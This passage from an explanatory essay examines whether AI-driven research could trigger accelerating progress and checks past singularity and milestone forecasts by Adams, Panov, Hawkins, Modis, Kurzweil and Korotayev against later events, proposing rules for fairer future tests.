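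Thorstad also examines an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who expected a 10 per cent increase in intelligence to produce a larger increase in the next generation. Chalmers gave the example of Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, cannot show that gains would stay as large through many rounds of improvement.

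The best reply is that progress can still accelerate as problems get harder, if the research effort grows fast enough. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but developers can copy an AI researcher as soon as they have the chips to run it. For example, if each doubling of performance requires 14 per cent more research and also produces AI that adds 20 per cent to the research effort, progress speeds up despite diminishing returns.

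The chess example is also weaker than it looks, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR has since published one, the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

These replies show that an acceleration is possible, and Thorstad can accept them without changing his main conclusion. Nobody has shown that AI would add enough research effort at every step, or that the supply of chips and experiments would keep up. But researchers can now estimate whether the condition holds for AI research.

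### AI systems in AI research

AI companies report that their own models do a growing share of their research. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

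These figures measure use, not the speed of progress. Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean better research. In its September report, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of its AI development.

People can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial shows why surveys are a poor substitute for measurements.

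Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI's contribution to AI research was already large enough to accelerate progress without any growth in staff or computing. They multiplied three quantities, whose product must be greater than 1:

1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Each year, developers had needed about a third as much computing to reach the same result, while research inputs had roughly tripled, so this is about 1.
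2. The response of capabilities to better algorithms is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
3. The response of research effort to AI capabilities is the unknown. For the product to exceed 1, it must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort per index point.

To roughly estimate the unknown quantity, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is too little for a self-sustaining acceleration.

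Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only human work, while much of the cost of research is computing for experiments. If people account for about a third of the cost, as in one estimate they cite, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort by only about 3 per cent per point.

Other assumptions make the feedback look stronger. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which the tools improved quickly. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, it would have been just enough to reach the threshold. The return to research is also uncertain. One estimate cited in the paper puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent if research inputs still tripled. But the rapid growth in computing used for AI coding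 suggests that research inputs are now growing faster, which would raise the threshold again.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably still too weak to cause an acceleration but is getting stronger. Their calculation is so uncertain that the acceleration could have already begun or might never come.

Passing the threshold might also produce only a short burst of growth. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated all the computing used by that process, training would still need half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where programs can check the results, as in coding and parts of mathematics, so progress could accelerate there while other abilities improve slowly.

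## Predicted dates that can now be checked

Several dates that people calculated from ever-shorter stages have now passed. One, in November 2026, came from Heinz von Foerster's equation for world population. The others came from lists of stages, and the oldest was calculated more than a century ago.

### Henry Adams and the year 1921

The American historian Henry Adams worked out a date in an essay of January 1909, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history by the kind of force that people used to explain the world. In the Religious Phase it was the power of gods and spirits, in the Mechanical Phase matter and motion, and in the Electric Phase electromagnetism. An Ethereal Phase of pure mathematics would follow. Adams borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity and made each phase last the square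 root of the one before:

1. The Mechanical Phase ran from 1600 to 1900, or 300 years.
2. The Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300², or 90,000 years.
3. The Electric Phase would last √300, or about 17.5 years, until 1917.
4. The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5, or about 4 years, and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

If the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two phases would take 20 and 4.5 years, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025. Adams called the difference negligible. The length of the last phase does change little, but the date of the limit moves by more than a century. He also allowed that a physicist might end the Mechanical Phase in about 1870, when the dynamo arrived. By the same arithmetic, the limit would have come in 1890, before he wrote the essay.

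Thought did not stop in 1921 or 2025. Physicists developed quantum mechanics a few years after 1921, and by then most of them had given up the ether, which Adams had named the last phase after. He was vague about what the limit would look like, suggesting either a long standstill or human control of cosmic forces. He added that if his scheme did not match the facts, the physicist should "assign new values to his variables".

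The arithmetic is also unsound, because the result of taking a square root depends on the unit of time. The Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600 months, so the next phase would last 60 months, or five years, and the limit would come in about 1905. Measured in centuries, the phases last 3, 1.73 and 1.32, which puts the limit in 2205. The series also has no natural end, since repeated square roots of 300 approach 1 rather than 0, so Adams got a final date only because he stopped after the Ethereal Phase.

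### Panov's 2004 and Hawkins's 2021

Gaps that shrink by a constant factor do not have these faults. The factor is the same whether the gaps are measured in months or centuries, and the gaps add up to a finite total. Panov calculated a date in this way from his own list. Kurzweil did not do so from his Countdown chart, though Korotayev notes that Panov's graph is a mirror image of Kurzweil's.

Panov's date for the limit was 2004. He had presented the list in 2003, and the date had passed by the time the English paper came out. His last event was in 1991, thirteen years before the limit. Dividing the remaining time by 2.67 at each step puts further revolutions in about 1999, 2002 and 2003. It is hard to name three events from those years that rank with the Industrial Revolution.

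Panov (2005) offered his list of revolutions as a hypothesis and wrote that no exact method exists for selecting them. *Prebiological Panspermia and the Hypothesis of the Self-Consistent Galaxy Origin of Life* says only that the limit fits "the present moment of time", which is too vague to be proved wrong. The same formula applied only to human history, from the Middle Palaeolithic onwards, gives 2064. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, also expects a turning point near the middle of the century, when history could branch in several directions.

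In 1983 Gerald Hawkins calculated that the next of his "mindsteps" would come in 2021, with others in 2045 and 2051, and that the series would end in 2053. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so if AI counts as a mindstep, his date was less than two years early. This is the closest match among these dates, but Hawkins did not say what the mindstep would be, and he thought it would probably take people by surprise.

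### Modis's two sets of dates

In 2002 Modis published forecasts from both his exponential and his logistic curve. His papers give different dates for the same forecast because he sometimes counted from 1995, the date of his last milestone, and sometimes from 2000, the year he treated as the present.

| Forecast | Wait | Counted from 1995 | Counted from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: next milestone | 13.4 years | 2008 | 2013 |
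| Exponential: end of the series | 25.3 years | 2020 | 2025 |
| Logistic: next milestone | 38 years | 2033 | 2038 |
| Logistic: the milestone after that | 83 years | 2078 | 2083 |

In his formula, each gap starts at a milestone, so the dates counted from 1995 are the ones consistent with the formula. When he said in 2002 that all remaining milestones would arrive before 2026, he was counting from the later starting point.

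The exponential curve fails on either count. In a review about twenty years after the original paper, Modis noted that it required milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. He took this as support for the logistic curve, but one curve's failure does not show that the other is right. The only logistic prediction anyone could check by then was that no milestone would come soon.

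Other S-curves that Modis fitted have a mixed record. His curve for American deaths from AIDS, fitted to data up to 1988, put the ceiling at 2.3 per cent of all deaths, and later data followed it closely until about 1995. His forecasts for the internet did much worse. In 2012 he wrote that the share of people online had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 per cent, would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union, and would reach a ceiling of 33 per cent elsewhere within ten years. The share is now over 90 per cent in both the United States and the European Union, and well over 60 per cent in the rest of the world. He had allowed for a second wave of growth, but only after about a decade of slow growth, and that slowdown did not happen.

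### Kurzweil's and Korotayev's dates

One of Kurzweil's dates has passed. In 2001 he predicted that in about 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card cost $1,599 in 2023, or about $930 in 2001 money. It performs about 80 trillion calculations per second at ordinary precision and about 660 trillion at very low precision, so it was 30 to 250 times too slow. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, as Hobbhahn and colleagues found for machine-learning chips, hardware will reach his figure ten to seventeen years late.

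Kurzweil's date for the Turing test, 2029, is still open, but the prediction is unusually well specified. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass by then. The rules have three judges question a computer and three people for two hours each, and at least two judges must take the computer for a person. A computer has already passed an easier version. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, has no comparable rules, so people may disagree afterwards about whether it happened.

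Korotayev's singularity dates, 2027 for Panov's list and 2029 for the canonical milestones, are also open. He expects a slowdown rather than an infinite rate, so an ordinary year in 2029 would not contradict him. But his curve for the canonical milestones also puts the next milestones after 1995 in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. AI could be one of these, but the other two have no obvious candidate. Korotayev could answer that the slowdown has already begun, but then growth no longer follows the curve, and the curve's singularity date has no special meaning.

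### How Modis added AI to his list

In his twenty-year review, Modis suggested that the milestone expected in about 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. His later preprint, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, already counted AI as the latest milestone. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) dated that milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic curve had predicted.

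Modis also rebuilt the list, which now begins with fire, 700,000 years ago, and has 14 milestones instead of 28. He argued that milestones before fire hardly affect the fit. He e-mailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, but most of the 128 events come from four lists: Sagan's, Boyer's, one he had drawn up with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. Four scientists reviewed the result, and each suggested one or two additions. The ChatGPT list is a doubtful safeguard against bias towards recent events, because the model was trained on texts written mostly by people living today.

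The last milestone includes big data and social media as well as AI. In 2012 Modis had illustrated that bias with Facebook, which someone had told him was as important as the internet. He asked whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. The 2025 paper repeats the passage and replies that the greatest events of the past 700,000 years are unlikely to be forgotten. That may be true, but it does not show that people today can tell which recent events will seem great later.

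With AI included, the fitted curve puts the next milestone in 2050 if it uses only the 56 events that appear at least twice, or in 2052 if it uses all 128. Modis kept a date of around 2050 in his 2026 paper. AI came 28 years after the internet, and the next milestone is predicted to come 27 or 29 years after AI, so the new curve shows no clear slowdown until the milestone after that, in 2085 or 2092.

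The revision also moved the peak of the curve, where change is fastest. Modis put it at about 1990 in 2002, but it now lies roughly three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI, at about 2015. The peak moved forward some 25 years in the 23 years between the papers. One would expect this if the peak depended on when the author was writing, though two fits are too few to establish that.

### Whether AI is a new epoch

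AI belongs to the epoch of electronic computers under the rule that an epoch needs a new medium, because a neural network is stored as numbers in ordinary memory chips. Benkirane's *Complexity in the Twenty-First Century* describes the digital revolution as a single upheaval comparable to the invention of writing and the printing press, a description broad enough to include AI.

The case for a new epoch depends on how AI processes information. Programmers used to write out the steps of a task, whereas a neural network learns from examples and can do things that nobody knows how to program step by step. But a rule that counts this large change as a new epoch would probably also have to count the stored-program computer of 1948, which let one machine do many different jobs, and perhaps the internet. Earlier history would then need equally fine divisions.

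It may also be too early to judge which recent events are milestones. In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate since the internet. That autumn a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present wave of AI research. If Modis missed a milestone that was happening as his chapter appeared, people in 2026 may also be misjudging recent events.

| Curve | If AI in 2023 is a milestone | If AI is part of the computer epoch | If it is too early to judge |
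|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | Fails, with one milestone where it required an endless series | Fails, with no milestone since 1995 | Fails either way |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | One of the three milestones due by 2024 | None of the three | At least two are missing |
| Modis's 2002 logistic | The milestone came after 28 years instead of 38 | Not yet tested, with the next milestone due in 2033 | Undecided |

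If AI counts as a milestone, the logistic model's prediction is the closest of the three, but the last gap still shrank, from 45 years to 28. That supports the claim that milestones arrive sooner and sooner, although the gap shrank less than the average on the canonical list. If AI does not count, more than 31 years have passed since the last milestone without another.

The choice of date matters as much as the choice of milestone. If AI dates from the image-recognition contest of 2012, it came exactly when Korotayev's hyperbola required a milestone. Dating the cluster by social media instead, from the year Facebook reached 100 million users, gives 2008, the first date on Modis's exponential. Each of the three curves can therefore claim a success or a near miss from the same cluster of events. (Modis says that he dates a milestone by when society began to feel its effects, but people can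 disagree about that by a decade or more.)

AI does not change the list of five media, where the latest date is still the arrival of electronic computers in about 1945. The gap between writing and computers was about 5,200 years, so a new medium could arrive at any time before about the year 7100 and each gap would still be shorter than the one before. This makes the claim that the gaps shrink almost impossible to refute with this list.

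### Cutting the list short

Another way to test a curve is to remove the latest milestones and see what it would have predicted. With Modis's average ratio of 0.47 between one gap and the next, and a last known gap of *g*, the gaps still to come add up to:

*g* × 0.47/(1 − 0.47) = 0.887*g*

The time from the last milestone to the end of the series should therefore be 0.887 times the last gap. The table applies this to the dates in Modis's 2012 chapter, with AI added at the end. The final column uses all the gaps before the cut instead of only the last one, and gives the end date that best fits their logarithms with the ratio kept at 0.47.

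| Last milestone included | Last gap (years) | End predicted from the last gap | End fitted to all gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of Rome, zero (560) | 997 | 1444 | About 1485 |
| Renaissance, printing (1461) | 901 | 2260 | About 1985 |
| Industrial Revolution (1777) | 316 | 2057 | About 2045 |
| Modern physics (1900) | 123 | 2009 | About 2015 |
| DNA, transistor (1950) | 50 | 1994 | About 2000 |
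| Internet (1995) | 45 | 2035 | About 2020 |
| AI (2023) | 28 | 2048 | About 2040 |

Predictions based on the last gap are very unstable. If the list is cut at 560, the predicted limit is 1444, which is earlier than the next milestone on the list. Adding that milestone moves the limit by 816 years. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale if the list is cut at 1950, when the predicted limit falls a year before the internet. The predictions jump because the ratio of 0.47 is only an average, and some gaps are almost as long as the one before.

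The predicted dates seem to converge as the list gets longer, but this is partly a result of how they are calculated. Once the last gap is only 50 years, the predicted end can be at most 44 years after the last milestone. Any list whose latest gaps are short will give a predicted end soon after its last milestone.

The fits to all the gaps are steadier, staying between about 1985 and 2045 from 1461 onwards. This is weak evidence of a real law, because all these shortened lists come from a modern list. Modis measured ages back from 2000, and his widening buckets spaced the milestones so that they converge near that year. Removing the latest milestones doesn't move the others, so the fit still partly recovers 2000. Someone writing in 1461 would have had no reason to choose the same milestones or the same spacing.

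### Rules for a fair future test

Most of these disputes arose because people made decisions after they had seen the outcome. A fair test of future milestones would settle five things in advance:

1. **What counts.** A written rule should define a milestone, and a panel that does not know the forecasts should apply it to every candidate, including AI.
2. **How to date it.** The date could be the first working example or the year when a tenth of adults use the invention, for instance. The same rule must apply to older milestones, as far as the evidence allows.
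3. **How long to wait.** The panel might judge an event only twenty years later, which would put off the decision on AI until 2043.
4. **What each curve predicts.** Each forecaster should state a starting point, a date and a margin of error. The comparison should also include a forecast with no acceleration.
5. **What counts as failure.** If a forecaster later refits a curve, the old forecast still receives a score and the new one counts as a separate forecast.

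If the panel accepted AI in 2023 as a milestone, the main forecasts would be:

| Assumption | Next milestone | The one after that |
|---|---|---|
| Each gap is 0.47 times the last | 2036 | 2042, with the series ending in 2048 |
| Gaps stay at 28 years | 2051 | 2079 |
| Modis's revised logistic | 2050–2052 | 2085–2092 |

Modis's slowdown and a constant pace both put the next milestone in about 2051, so its date would not show which is right, and it might not rule out acceleration either. In the dates from Modis's 2012 chapter, each gap between milestones is 0.14 to 1.09 times as long as the one before, so a next milestone anywhere from about 2027 to 2054 would fit the past pattern.

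Counting the milestones up to a fixed year would work better. If the gaps kept shrinking by about half, many milestones would arrive in quick succession by 2060, while the other two assumptions allow only one. If the panel waited twenty years before judging each event, it could give its verdict in 2080.
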